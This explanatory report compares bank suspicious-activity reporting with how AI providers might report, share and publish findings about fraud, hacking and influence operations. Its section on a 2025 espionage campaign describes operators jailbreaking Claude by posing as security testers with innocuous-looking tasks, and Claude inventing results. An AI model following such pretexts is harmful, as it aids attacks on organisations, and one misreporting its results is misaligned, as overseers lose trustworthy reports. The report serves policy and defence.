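Suppose a bookkeeper in Ohio normally uses her bank account to receive her salary and pay her rent. One day $9,400 arrives from a stranger, and the same afternoon she tries to send $9,100 to a cryptocurrency exchange. The bank's software flags the payments because they don't fit her history. A bank investigator finds two similar transfers from other strangers in the past month and phones her to ask about them. She says she is helping a man she met online. She may be a money mule, someone who passes on stolen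 money, perhaps without knowing it.

The bank must report a transaction of at least $5,000 if it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that, for example, the money comes from crime or somebody arranged the payment to evade the reporting rules. A payment also qualifies if it is unusual for the customer and the bank, having looked into it, knows of no reasonable explanation. "Reason to suspect" means that a bank can break the rule by overlooking what it should have noticed. Attempted payments count, and smaller payments can be added together to reach $5,000. The bookkeeper's transfers easily meet the test, and the bank doesn't have to decide whether she is a criminal or a victim.

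A bank has 30 days to report suspicious activity, starting when it first detects facts that may justify a report. An alert alone doesn't normally start this period, because FinCEN allows time to review it. A bank that has no suspect can take another 30 days to look for one. If the crime needs immediate attention, such as a laundering scheme that is still running, the bank must also telephone the police immediately.

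The form has boxes for the suspect, the dates, the amounts and the type of activity, and a space where the investigator explains in plain language what looked wrong. The bank must keep a copy and the supporting documents for five years. Law enforcement agencies can get those documents without a subpoena.

Nobody at the bank may tell the bookkeeper about the report. If she later sues and demands a copy, the bank must refuse and inform FinCEN of the request. The bank can still talk to her about the payments. The *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* (2026), issued by FinCEN and the banking regulators, confirms that a bank may warn a customer about money mule schemes or say that it is closing an account over suspected fraud. She may well guess from this that the bank filed a report, but the bank hasn't broken the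 rule by giving her those facts.

A safe harbour protects the bank and its staff from liability for making the report and for not telling the person reported. Courts have disagreed about whether this protection requires good faith. In 1997 the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, required a good-faith suspicion that a crime might have occurred. Two years later the Second Circuit found no such condition in the statute.

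The penalties for not reporting can be very large. TD Bank pleaded guilty in October 2024 and agreed to pay more than $1.8 billion, according to Traders Union's *FinCEN highlights seven BSA-driven cases in law enforcement awards*. Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) reports that in August 2026 FinCEN imposed a $125 million penalty on UBS Financial Services, FinCEN's largest ever on a securities broker under the Bank Secrecy Act, the law that requires these reports. Penalties of this size usually follow years of poor monitoring rather than a single overlooked payment. But a bank faces no penalty for an honest report about an innocent customer, so when its staff are unsure, the cautious choice is to file.

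### What investigators do with the reports

Financial institutions filed more than 4.1 million suspicious activity reports (SARs) in 2025, about 8% more than the year before, according to Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026). Banks, savings associations and credit unions filed 2.19 million of them. OlarteMoure's *Where Dirty Money Stops* gives a higher total, 4.8 million, from FinCEN's annual review. That figure covers the fiscal year ending in September, but a three-month shift can hardly explain a gap of 700,000. The two counts may treat corrected or follow-up reports differently. Filings have grown quickly. Banks filed about 975,000 in 2018, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Fighting Money Laundering with the Bank Secrecy Act*.

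The four million reports go into a database instead of being investigated one by one. According to FinCEN (2024), more than 25,000 people at 472 agencies are allowed to use the database, and they searched it over 2.3 million times in fiscal 2023. A detective can search for a suspect's name to see whether any bank has reported him. The report about the bookkeeper might sit unread for two years, until the police investigate the man she was helping and find that he received money from her.

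Analysts can also combine reports from banks that each saw only a small part of a crime. Morrison Foerster notes that in September 2026 FinCEN linked 33,904 reports to about $12.7 billion in suspected cryptocurrency investment scams.

Surveys give very different impressions of how useful bank reports are to law enforcement. GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020) found that more than 72% of staff at six federal law enforcement agencies had used Bank Secrecy Act reports in investigations between 2015 and 2018. But *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018), a survey of 19 institutions by the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, found that a median of only 4% of their suspicious activity reports (SARs) led to any follow-up from law enforcement. Those institutions reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed some 640,000 SARs. If 4% of all those SARs led to follow-up, investigators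 contacted the bank about roughly one alert in 600.

Both results could be correct. GAO's 72% is the share of people who had used at least some reports, including the routine ones banks file on cash transactions over $10,000, so it doesn't show that most SARs are useful. The banks' 4% counts only reports that somebody contacted them about. A detective can read a SAR without calling the bank, so the true share of useful SARs is probably above 4%.

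Better evidence is hard to get because the agencies that use the reports usually don't record whether they helped. MeriTalk quotes GAO's finding that FinCEN therefore "can't provide feedback to banks about the reports' effectiveness". GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* shows that banks had already told the agency that the reports took a lot of work and that they wanted to know which ones mattered. A provision of the U.S. Code (2020) requires statistics on how often the data lead to a subpoena, a warrant or other action. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) still called on the Justice Department to improve its figures.

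The cost is easier to see. GAO estimated that 11 banks each spent between about $14,000 and $21 million on complying with the Act in 2018, according to RegReport's *Report outlines key tools law enforcement using to follow, prosecute money laundering* (2020). Small banks generally spent more in proportion to their size. The ten largest filers sent about 48% of all SARs in fiscal 2023. Under a similar law, a few very large AI companies would probably send most of the reports, but a small one would still have to pay for reviewers and lawyers.

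Reporting also harms some customers, because banks may close an account rather than keep investigating it. The rule doesn't require a bank to drop a customer after filing. American Banker's *Fincen is forcing banks to rethink some customer relationships*, an opinion article, observes that for decades a bank could report a customer and keep them. But closing the account costs less than filing again every few months, and staff who fear revealing a SAR may refuse to explain the closure. The filing totals don't show how many people lose an account this way, or how many of them did nothing wrong.

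### Fewer doubtful reports, more explanation

In 2025 and 2026 regulators tried to reduce work that produced little of value. In October 2025 FinCEN told banks that a payment near $10,000, the threshold for reporting cash transactions, doesn't by itself require a suspicious activity report (FinCEN 2025). A bank needs some reason to think the customer chose the amount to avoid the cash report. FinCEN also said that banks don't need to open a separate review of every customer they have reported. In 2000 it had suggested that banks file a new report at least every 90 days while suspicious activity continued, and this had gradually become an expectation that they would carry out such reviews. Banks also don't have to record why they decided not to file a report, which FinCEN had encouraged but never required.

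The September 2026 statement on talking to customers did not change the law either. The regulators issued it because banks had asked how they could explain a fraud investigation without breaking the secrecy rule, which suggests that some banks had been saying less than they were allowed to.

Bigger changes are still proposals. In April 2026, FinCEN and three banking regulators proposed that banks concentrate on their riskiest customers, and the Federal Reserve followed with its own version in July. *Fed proposal calls for higher threshold for BSA/AML citation* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the Fed's version would have supervisors emphasise "systemic" flaws over "isolated" ones. A bank with a sound system would then face less risk from one missed SAR.

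The Treasury is also considering higher reporting thresholds and some allowance for how long a bank has known a customer, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026). Prices have roughly doubled since 1996, so the $5,000 threshold now applies to payments worth about half as much in real terms as it did then.

### The crying wolf model

In *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (2006), the economist Előd Takáts showed how higher fines for failing to report money laundering can lead to fewer convictions. In his model, a bank can pay to examine a transfer before deciding whether to report it, and the government decides how hard to investigate. The government fines the bank if it proves that an unreported transfer was money laundering.

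In an example with numbers invented to fit his formulas, 100 of 1,000 transfers are laundering. When the bank examines a transfer, it gets a signal, "suspicious" or "normal", that is right 80% of the time. If it examines all 1,000, it will find 260 suspicious, 80 of which are laundering, and 740 normal, 20 of which are laundering. So about 31% of the suspicious transfers are laundering, compared with less than 3% of the normal ones.

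If the bank reports only the suspicious transfers, the government can focus its investigations on them. Suppose it investigates hard enough to discover the truth about 80% of the reported transfers and 7% of the others. It then catches 64 of the 80 launderers in the first group and one or two of the 20 in the second, about 65 in all.

The bank must also decide whether to report a transfer that looks normal. Filing a report costs it $100 in staff time. There is a 2.7% chance that the transfer is laundering and, if it is, a 7% chance that the government would find out, so a bank that doesn't file has about a 0.19% chance of being fined. If the fine is $30,000, not filing costs the bank $57 on average, so it doesn't file. If the fine is $60,000, not filing costs $114 on average, so it files. The same calculation applies to all 740 normal-looking transfers, so at the higher fine the bank reports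 every transfer.

The government now has 1,000 reports but can't use them to tell which transfers are suspicious. In the model, its best option is to spread the same total effort evenly across the reports, which lets it discover the truth about 26% of them and catch 26 launderers instead of 65.

| Fine for a missed launderer | What the bank does | Reports | Launderers caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Examines nothing | 0 | 26 |
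| $30,000 | Reports suspicious transfers | 260 | About 65 |
| $60,000 | Reports every transfer | 1,000 | 26 |

In the first row, there is no fine, so the bank has no reason to pay for examining transfers, and the government again has to search without knowing where to look. Reporting everything helps the government no more than reporting nothing, and it costs more.

The result depends on several assumptions. The government can see that a bank filed a report, but not how worried the bank was. The bank is always somewhat unsure, and it is penalized for failing to report but not for a false alarm. Nobody can check later what the bank knew when it decided, because otherwise the government could punish only the banks that ignored a clear warning.

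Takáts proposes lowering the fine or charging banks a fee for each report. In the example, a $50 fee would raise the cost of filing to $150, above the $114 cost of not filing, so the bank would stop reporting normal transfers even with the $60,000 fine. The government could return the money to the industry as a whole, since the purpose of the fee is to make each bank think before filing. He also suggests a period without fines for banks that report well.

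Takáts also finds, more surprisingly, that the fine for not reporting should fall as the crime becomes more harmful. The government investigates harmful crimes harder, so a bank that stays silent is more likely to be caught, and a smaller fine has the same effect. After a terrible attack, politicians usually want to raise both the fine and the number of investigators, a mistake Takáts thinks Congress made with the Patriot Act after 11 September 2001.

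### Whether banks really cry wolf

Takáts found that American data up to 2004 fitted his model. Fines rose steeply and reports increased every year, but money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. FinCEN complained in 2005 that banks seemed to be filing reports to avoid trouble "regardless of whether the conduct or transaction identified is suspicious". Someone falsely reported Bob Dole, the former presidential candidate, for money laundering.

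The prosecution figures are only suggestive. Prosecutors may have shifted to terrorism cases after 2001, and a SAR can help convict a fraudster or a drug dealer who never faces a laundering charge. The FinCEN complaint is more direct evidence, though it describes what officials believed about banks' motives.

Two studies of Italy seem to reach conflicting conclusions. In *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019) compared banks that inspectors had visited in 2012 and 2013 with banks they had not visited. Inspected banks later filed more reports, mainly when the inspection led to formal action against them. The increase included high-risk reports as well as poor ones.

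dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues (2022), in *Are Bankers “Crying Wolf”?*, studied the years from 2009 to 2012, after Italy had told banks to rely more on their own judgement of risk. They concluded that false reports had probably increased and that Italian bankers were likely to cry wolf. They also concluded that banks had missed fewer real launderers, but they inferred this from their model, since nobody can count the launderers that everyone missed.

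The studies looked at different changes. An inspector who finds a suspicious payment that a bank ignored can show its staff what they should have reported, whereas a general instruction to use their judgement may leave them guessing. Gara and colleagues also worked at the Bank of Italy and its financial intelligence unit, which carried out the inspections, though this doesn't make their comparison wrong. The evidence suggests that pressure can improve reporting if it comes with detailed feedback. American banks have been under a lot of pressure but say they have received little feedback.

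### What would carry over to AI providers

Some of Takáts's assumptions fit AI providers worse than banks. A provider can send the police the threatening messages, so officers can judge how serious they are. If it keeps the conversation, a regulator can later check what the reviewer saw and whether the decision was reasonable. Lawmakers could therefore penalise a provider for ignoring clear evidence without penalising it for every attack it failed to predict. If they penalised every missed attack, a provider would have even more reason than a bank to report everything, because a user's words are usually harder to interpret than a payment.

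A fee per report would work badly for threats to life. A $50 charge wouldn't influence OpenAI, and a charge large enough to do so might make a reviewer hesitate over a real murder plan. Police could instead discourage careless reports by telling each provider how many of its referrals were useful and publishing the totals. This would also give providers the feedback that banks lack.

AI providers could send every American case to one central office, which would find the right police force and notice when two providers had reported the same person. For fraud, the office could also combine partial evidence from separate reports, as FinCEN does. But the bank database is valuable largely because thousands of officials can search it years later. A similar archive of chats would let officials look up what people had confided about their marriages or illnesses. For violence, the office could instead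 pass on urgent cases and delete reports that the police had checked and found harmless.

A common reporting form would be useful and cheap. It could include the exact words that caused concern, the likely target, any mention of a weapon and how the provider knows who the user is. It should also record which messages an employee has read, because this can affect what American police may open without a warrant. A box for marking urgent reports would help too, although providers would soon tick it every time if they faced penalties for underestimating urgency.

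The safe harbour is worth copying only with a good-faith condition, so that an employee who maliciously reports a former partner gets no protection. It would also give providers an unbalanced incentive to report, because they could be sued for staying silent but not for reporting. Legislators could correct this by also protecting a provider that reviewed a case carefully, decided not to report it and recorded its reasons. Because that record would matter, FinCEN's decision to stop encouraging banks to keep one is a poor model for AI.

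Permanent secrecy would be a mistake. It protects investigations and the bank employees who file reports, but it also means that a customer may never learn about a false one. The man near Seoul found out that Anthropic had reported him when police searched his home. A user whose file stayed in a database would have no chance to correct it. Secrecy could end when the police close the case, unless they can show a continuing danger. Until then, providers could follow the rule that lets banks discuss the facts but not the report, so a banned user could at least learn which messages had broken the provider's rules.

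A 30-day deadline might suit a report about a slow fraud that several companies need to piece together, but it would be far too long in the case of the Florida analyst, who planned to kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. The bank rule partly solves this problem by requiring a phone call in urgent cases and a written report later.

Other parts of the bank reporting system have no good equivalent for AI providers. A bank must verify its customers' identities, whereas a provider may have only an email address and a payment card that might be stolen. A bank also has a record of transactions. The bookkeeper received $9,400 and tried to send $9,100, whatever she intended. When a user writes that he will shoot someone, the words may be the only evidence, and nothing like the $5,000 threshold can exclude minor cases. Of the SARs filed in fiscal 2023, about 1.75 million mentioned fraud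 and only about 1,500 mentioned terrorist financing. A system for violent threats would have to find cases at least that rare, using much weaker evidence.

Chats are also more private than most payments. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that customers have no Fourth Amendment protection for records their bank keeps about them, which made it easier for the government to require banks to monitor accounts. Courts may not extend that reasoning to chats, so requiring AI providers to monitor chats would be riskier than requiring them to report the misuse they find.

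### Proposals for a similar duty

The closest American attempt to extend the bank model to online services was the See Something, Say Something Online Act, introduced in 2020, before ChatGPT. Its sponsors, the senators Joe Manchin and John Cornyn, compared it to bank reporting. The bill would have required online services to tell the Justice Department within 30 days about "suspicious transmissions" connected with violent crime, terrorism or serious drug offences. It covered private messages and would probably have covered chatbots. A service that failed to report could have lost the protection of section 230 for what its users posted. The senators reintroduced the bill in 2021 and 2023, but Congress did not pass it.

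The bill met most of the conditions for the crying wolf problem. Services would have risked a serious loss for failing to report, but not for making false reports, and the duty covered transmissions they should reasonably have known about as well as those they had found. A careful company would have scanned more messages and reported nearly anything that mentioned drugs or violence. The threat might have been weaker for an AI provider, since section 230 may not protect what its own model writes.

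Other proposals borrow banking law's requirement that companies know who their customers are. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that cloud companies identify customers who rent enough computing power to train the most advanced models, and report the risky ones to the government. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would require cloud companies to verify the identities of foreign customers and report any who trained a large AI model that could help with malicious hacking.

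These schemes avoid one weakness of a duty based on chats, because a cloud company can measure how much computing power a customer uses, much as a bank can see the size of a payment. But they are meant to reveal who is building dangerous models. Someone who uses ChatGPT to plan a shooting or write romance scams needs too little computing power to reach any such threshold.

### Whether providers can file SARs now

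An AI provider that discovers a fraud can't simply report it through the channel banks use. FinCEN's list of institutions that must file includes banks, casinos, money transfer businesses, securities brokers and some insurers and lenders, but no AI or cloud companies. Banks may also report suspicious transactions voluntarily and are covered by the safe harbour when they do, but the regulation extends neither provision to a company like OpenAI. If a provider began moving customers' money itself, it might have to register as a money transfer business and file SARs about those payments, but its chat logs still wouldn't be bank records.

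An AI provider also could not join the scheme that legally protects registered financial institutions when they share suspicions with each other. According to FinCEN (2025), more than 6,100 institutions had registered by fiscal 2024, and 48,223 suspicious activity reports that year mentioned information from the scheme. That is only about 1% of all such reports, so even banks that are allowed to share information seldom cite it in their reports.

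A provider can still report a scam to the FBI, including through its Internet Crime Complaint Center, or contact the bank that holds the scammer's account. A credible tip to the bank could lead to a suspicious activity report (SAR), because it may give the bank "reason to suspect" the payments. But if the Stored Communications Act covers chats, it may stop the provider from revealing what the user wrote about an ordinary fraud. Congress could fix this without requiring more reporting by letting providers send FinCEN or a bank the account number and the few messages that show the fraud, and by protecting them from liability when they act in good faith.

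## Warning targets and other companies about fraud and hacking

A provider that discovers fraud or hacking often has someone more useful to tell than the police, such as the hacked company's engineers or the scam victim's bank. It therefore has to decide whom to tell first.

### Who can use the information

The best recipient is usually whoever can interrupt the scheme soonest.

| Recipient | What it needs from the provider | What it can do |
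|---|---|---|
| Hacked organisation | Times, server addresses, names of stolen accounts | Shut the intruder out |
| Bank or payment company | Account numbers and the requests for money | Hold or trace payments |
| Social network, app store or web host | Profiles, apps or web domains | Remove them and tell their users |
| Another AI provider | Account details and methods | Look for the same group on its own service |
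| Software maker | A description of the flaw the hackers found | Fix it for every customer |
| Cybersecurity agency | Technical details and a list of targets | Warn many organisations at once |

One break-in can affect many organisations. In September 2026, Anthropic described criminals who broke into a software company and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. The software company is the natural one to tell first, because it knows how to reach them all. But it may be embarrassed and slow to warn them, so the provider could give it a day or two and then warn the customers itself.

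Defenders look for intruders by searching their records for indicators of compromise, which are technical traces such as server addresses, web domains and the fingerprints of malware files. Some of these go out of date quickly. The Russian espionage group in the same report had software that rebuilt its malware whenever a security product detected it, so a file's fingerprint might be useless within a day. Attackers find it harder to change their methods, such as how they trick staff into signing in. A provider should send the fingerprints and addresses immediately, and describe the methods once it understands them.

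The Russian group also copied whole mailboxes. If a provider had emailed a warning to one of those victims, the intruders might have read it. A phone call is safer, and so is a message through a national cybersecurity agency, which the victim is also more likely to believe.

### How sure to be

A provider can warn a hacking target without accusing anybody, because the target needs to know which server attacked it and when, but not who directed the attack. A mistaken warning mostly wastes some of an engineer's time, so the provider can act on weaker evidence than it would need before reporting someone to the police.

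Suppose checking a warning costs a company $5,000 in staff time, and an early warning saves it $200,000 if hackers have broken in. Warning the company is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a break-in is above 2.5%. Both figures are invented, and companies would start to ignore a provider that sent too many false alarms, but the threshold would still be low.

Telling a bank that its customer is a scammer requires much better evidence, because the bank may close the account of someone who did nothing wrong. The provider can sometimes avoid this problem by asking the bank to check one payment. Unlike the provider, the bank can see where the money came from and where it went.

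### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group that it believes was sponsored by the Chinese state using Claude to break into other organisations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The operators had told Claude that they worked for cybersecurity firms and were testing defences. Each task looked legitimate on its own, but the sustained activity eventually alerted Anthropic. At its peak the group sent thousands of requests, several per second.

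Anthropic spent ten days working out the full extent of the campaign. During that time it banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations "as appropriate", and coordinated with authorities. It also notified industry partners, and it published a report in November.

The report leaves out how many organisations Anthropic warned and when. The timing could have mattered a lot. In one of the report's examples, Claude took only two to six hours to copy a database and sort through it, so a target warned on the first day might have kept data that it would have lost by the tenth.

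Anthropic did have a reason to check before telling any target that it had lost data. Claude often exaggerated its results to the hackers and sometimes invented them, such as by claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work. Anthropic's investigators confirmed only "a handful" of successful intrusions. If a handful means five, each of the 30 targets had about a one in six chance of a break-in, far above the 2.5% in the invented example. The best approach would have been to tell all 30 immediately that somebody had attacked them, then follow up once the investigators knew which attacks had succeeded.

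### The complaint about missing details

The public report was little help to organisations that Anthropic had not contacted. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, points out that the report contained no indicators of compromise, so defenders could not check whether the same group had attacked them. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes a security consultant who rated the report "90% Flex 10% Value". Another specialist complained that it omitted which tools the hackers had used and what they had stolen. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of frightening people so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence.

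The missing details are weak evidence for LeCun's accusation about Anthropic's motives, and SC Media noted that their absence did not invalidate Anthropic's claims. The complaint about usefulness is stronger. Anthropic could have argued that the group mostly used freely available security tools, whose fingerprints would also match many honest testers, but that wouldn't explain why it left out the addresses of the group's servers. Anthropic may have given those addresses to authorities and partners privately, but a small company that wasn't a partner would not have received them.

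Anthropic's later publications largely address the complaint. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) used MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hackers' techniques, to sort the attacks Anthropic had investigated. The September 2026 report then listed indicators for many of its cases, including web domains and server addresses. Some of these were already several months old, so the hackers had probably abandoned some of the servers. Defenders would benefit more from a short technical notice within days and the full account later.

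### The fake dating agency and the fake law firms

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes two scam networks that very likely operated from Cambodia. One advertised a dating and escort service to Indonesian men on social media. A chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist sent them to Telegram, where scammers persuaded them to pay more and more for a series of "tasks". OpenAI thinks this network was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month, though most of the evidence came from the scammers' own messages.

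OpenAI could identify at least some of the victims. The scammers had ChatGPT write status reports that gave each man's identity, the staff assigned to him and the sum they hoped to take from him at the end. OpenAI blacked out the identities when it published an extract.

OpenAI banned the accounts, but its chapter on the case doesn't mention contacting the men, or passing details to Telegram or the banks and payment services that handled the money. It says only that OpenAI is dedicated to working with "industry peers and authorities". The company may have done more privately. If it didn't, it missed a good opportunity, because a bank could have used a list of people about to lose money to stop the next payment, and Telegram could have warned the men in the app where they were talking to the scammers.

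The other network targeted people who had already lost money to fraud. It posed as at least six law firms and the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, and promised to recover the victims' losses for a fee. The scammers mostly used ChatGPT to translate their conversations with victims, so OpenAI had the text but may not have known who the victims were. The FBI and at least one of the impersonated law firms had already issued public alerts. OpenAI again does not name anyone who received its findings.

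Even with the victims' names, OpenAI would have struggled to warn them directly. Someone who has just lost their savings could reasonably suspect another scam if a stranger told them their lawyer was a fraud too. They are more likely to believe their own bank or the police. In Operation Level Up, FBI agents contact people who seem to be in the middle of a cryptocurrency investment scam. By January 2025 they had notified 4,323 people, 76% of whom hadn't realised it was a scam. That is good evidence that many victims don't already know, and that a provider with names should find someone who can reach them.

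Anthropic was more specific about whom it told in a similar case. A Chinese studio ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude played many of the supposed women and men. At least 25,000 people talked to these characters in two weeks of April 2026. Anthropic published the studio's web domains, gave Apple and Google details of its app store accounts, and told the other AI companies whose models the studio had used. It doesn't mention warning the people who talked to the characters. Apple and Google were probably better placed to do so, since they know who installed each app. Anthropic's transparency page gives the number of bans and appeals but not of warnings to victims, so outsiders can't tell how often it arranges them.

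### The American law on sharing cyber threats

American companies have legal protection when they share information about hacking. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* explains that Congress authorised companies to share it with the government and each other. The American Public Power Association notes that the Act makes sharing voluntary and gives limited protection from liability and antitrust claims. Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026* adds that the Act exempts the shared information from public-records requests.

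The Act's permission applies "notwithstanding any other provision of law". A provider should therefore be able to share an attacker's server address even if the Stored Communications Act covers the chat where it found the address. It must first remove any personal information that it knows isn't directly related to the threat.

Warnings about fraud get much less legal protection. The 2015 Act covers threats to computer systems and the data on them, which would include a fake sign-in page that steals passwords. The Indonesian men sent their money willingly, without being hacked, so a tip to their banks would probably fall outside the Act.

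The Act has also become unreliable. It expired on 30 September 2025, and Congress revived it in November, but only until 30 January (Morrison Foerster, *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015’s Lapse?*). After another short gap, Congress renewed it in February 2026, retroactively to the original expiry date (*Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*). A stopgap law then moved the deadline to 11 December (DiMolfetta (2026), *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). On 8 December the House introduced a bill to extend it again (Matishak (2026), *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*).

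Few people openly oppose the Act itself. Starks (2026) reports in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* that 35 business groups want a ten-year renewal and that senior Trump administration officials want a straightforward extension. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, has held out for limits on the federal cybersecurity agency, which he says has threatened free speech. Matishak expects the committee to have a new chair next year, which may end the deadlock.

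Sharing doesn't become illegal when the Act lapses, but companies lose its protection and have to rely on other laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) observes that the short renewals make planning difficult. Backdating a renewal only partly helps, because a lawyer deciding whether to approve a warning during a lapse can't count on Congress to protect it later.

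### Sharing between AI companies

The largest AI companies also share information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they signed a voluntary agreement, which the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes as deliberately narrow. It covers flaws in the models, attempts to manipulate them or gain unauthorised access, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons. Companies may use the information they receive only for listed safety and security purposes.

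The agreement suits some hacking cases well. If a group has found a way to trick Claude into attacking networks, OpenAI can use that information to check whether the same trick works on its own models. A romance scammer who asks ChatGPT to translate love letters hasn't manipulated the model and won't cause a catastrophe, so the agreement probably doesn't cover his case. Anthropic told other AI companies about the dating apps, which shows that providers can share such cases, but there is no sign of a standing arrangement to share them.

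The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have shared information about security flaws and collections of jailbreaks (prompts that bypass a model's safeguards). The Forum also plans to try sharing information with AI companies that aren't members, which would help when banned users move to a smaller provider.

In April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet, announced that they would use the Forum to share information about Chinese efforts to copy their models, according to FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026). These competitors agreed to cooperate when they were the victims, so they could probably also share information about scams that harm other people.

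### Older schemes and shared ban lists

Other internet companies have shared information about abuse for years. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, which Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded in 2017, keeps a database of hashes of terrorist images and videos. Lantern, a child-safety programme that the industry's Tech Coalition launched in 2023, also lets companies share account details, such as usernames and email addresses. During Lantern's pilot, a tip from the file-storage company Mega led Meta to remove more than 10,000 profiles, pages and accounts.

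Under Lantern's rules, a company that receives a tip should treat it as a lead and investigate before acting. AI providers should do the same. If they all automatically banned anyone whom one of them had banned, a single mistake could shut a person out of every major model. Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans in the first half of 2026. If five other companies had copied those bans, there could have been as many as 252,000 wrongful bans to reverse. A shared list could also include people whose accounts had been stolen.

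British banks have long used a fraud database run by Cifas. A member must have evidence strong enough to take to the police before it lists someone, and an entry can last six years. People can see their entries and challenge them, but some have still struggled to open an ordinary bank account because of an entry they disputed. A similar list shared by AI providers would need at least the same protections. A company that withdrew an accusation should also have to tell everyone who had received it.

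### Antitrust, privacy and defamation

Competitors who agree to refuse the same customer may break antitrust law, but they take much less risk if they share facts and decide separately what to do. In *Cement Manufacturers Protective Association v. United States* (1925), the Supreme Court allowed cement makers to exchange information that helped them avoid fraud by building contractors. AI companies could exchange warnings in much the same way, as long as they did not discuss prices or business plans.

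If the Stored Communications Act covers chats, it lets a provider give a user's name and email address to another private company but restricts giving the same details to American officials. Because the Act protects the contents of chats more strictly, a provider might be able to tell a bank whom it suspects but not show it the messages that made it suspicious. European law recognises fraud prevention as a legitimate interest, though a company may share only what is necessary. The EU also restricts private registers of criminal offences, which could make a shared list of suspected fraudsters unlawful.

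A provider that wrongly tells a bank that someone is a fraudster could also face a defamation claim, even if it tells nobody else. American and English law generally protect honest statements to someone with a good reason to hear them, but not malicious ones. The provider can reduce the risk by describing what it saw. For example, it could tell the bank that a user wrote messages asking strangers to pay into a particular account, rather than call the account's owner a criminal. The description is also more useful to the bank.

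### Whether the law requires a warning

No general American law requires an AI provider to warn a person whom one of its users is defrauding or hacking. The 2015 Act says that it creates no duty to share information about a threat. Breach-notification laws generally bind only the organisation that was hacked. A victim who sued for negligence would have the same difficulty proving a duty as victims of violence have, and courts are reluctant to award damages for negligence that causes only financial loss.

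The EU's main cybersecurity directive, NIS2, requires some digital companies to tell their customers how to protect themselves against a serious threat. That might help a business if hackers are targeting its Claude account. It wouldn't help the organisations on the espionage group's list unless they were also Anthropic's customers.

Australia has gone further on fraud. Its Scams Prevention Framework, which Parliament passed in 2025, can require companies in designated industries to take reasonable steps to detect and disrupt scams, and to pass intelligence about them to the regulator. The government planned to start with banks, telecoms companies and certain digital platforms, including social media. The initial list did not include AI providers, although a provider may see a scam being written before any bank or social media company knows about it.

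## Publishing what was found

A provider can phone a hacked company or a scam victim's bank. But an influence operation may target every voter in a country, and the provider can reach them only by publishing what it knows.

Prosecution is rarely an alternative to publication, because in many countries it is legal to write a misleading political article under a false name, and the writer may live where no foreign court can reach him. Exposure can work without a conviction because influence operations depend on concealment. Readers who learn that Russian operators control a supposedly independent think tank can judge even its accurate articles accordingly.

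Other companies can use the findings too. In 2025 OpenAI used Anthropic's public reporting to link an operation to one it had already disrupted.

### Threat reports since 2024

OpenAI's first threat report, in February 2024, described five hacking groups linked to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. Microsoft had investigated them with OpenAI and published its own account the same day. OpenAI's first report on influence operations, in May 2024, also covered five. By October 2026 the company had exposed 30 such operations, about one a month, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

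Google and Anthropic began publishing comparable reports in early 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) notes that Google's reporting covered everyone from scammers to state-aligned groups, and that Meta has long published quarterly reports about influence operations on its social networks.

The companies organise their reports differently. OpenAI usually gives each operation its own chapter, covering who ran it, what they did and how far it spread. Google's 2025 report grouped government-backed users of its Gemini model by country and focused mostly on whether AI had given them new abilities. It found that AI mainly saved them time.

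| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google (January 2025) | Microsoft (February 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | Single operations, including influence campaigns and scams | Notable cases across seven areas of harm | Patterns of use by country | Five state-linked hacking groups |
| Attribution | Often a country, sometimes an organisation | Ranges from states to unnamed criminals | Countries and known groups | Countries, with code names for groups |
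| Effect | A rating from 1 to 6 for many influence operations | Numbers of targets or victims in some cases | Whether AI gave users new abilities | Whether AI led to new kinds of attack |
| Technical detail | Some web domains, hashtags and lists of techniques | Web domains and server addresses in many recent cases | Types of task, with examples | A list of techniques |
| Action | Bans, and some sharing with authorities and companies | Bans, and some sharing with authorities and companies | Stronger safeguards for Gemini | Closed the groups' accounts |

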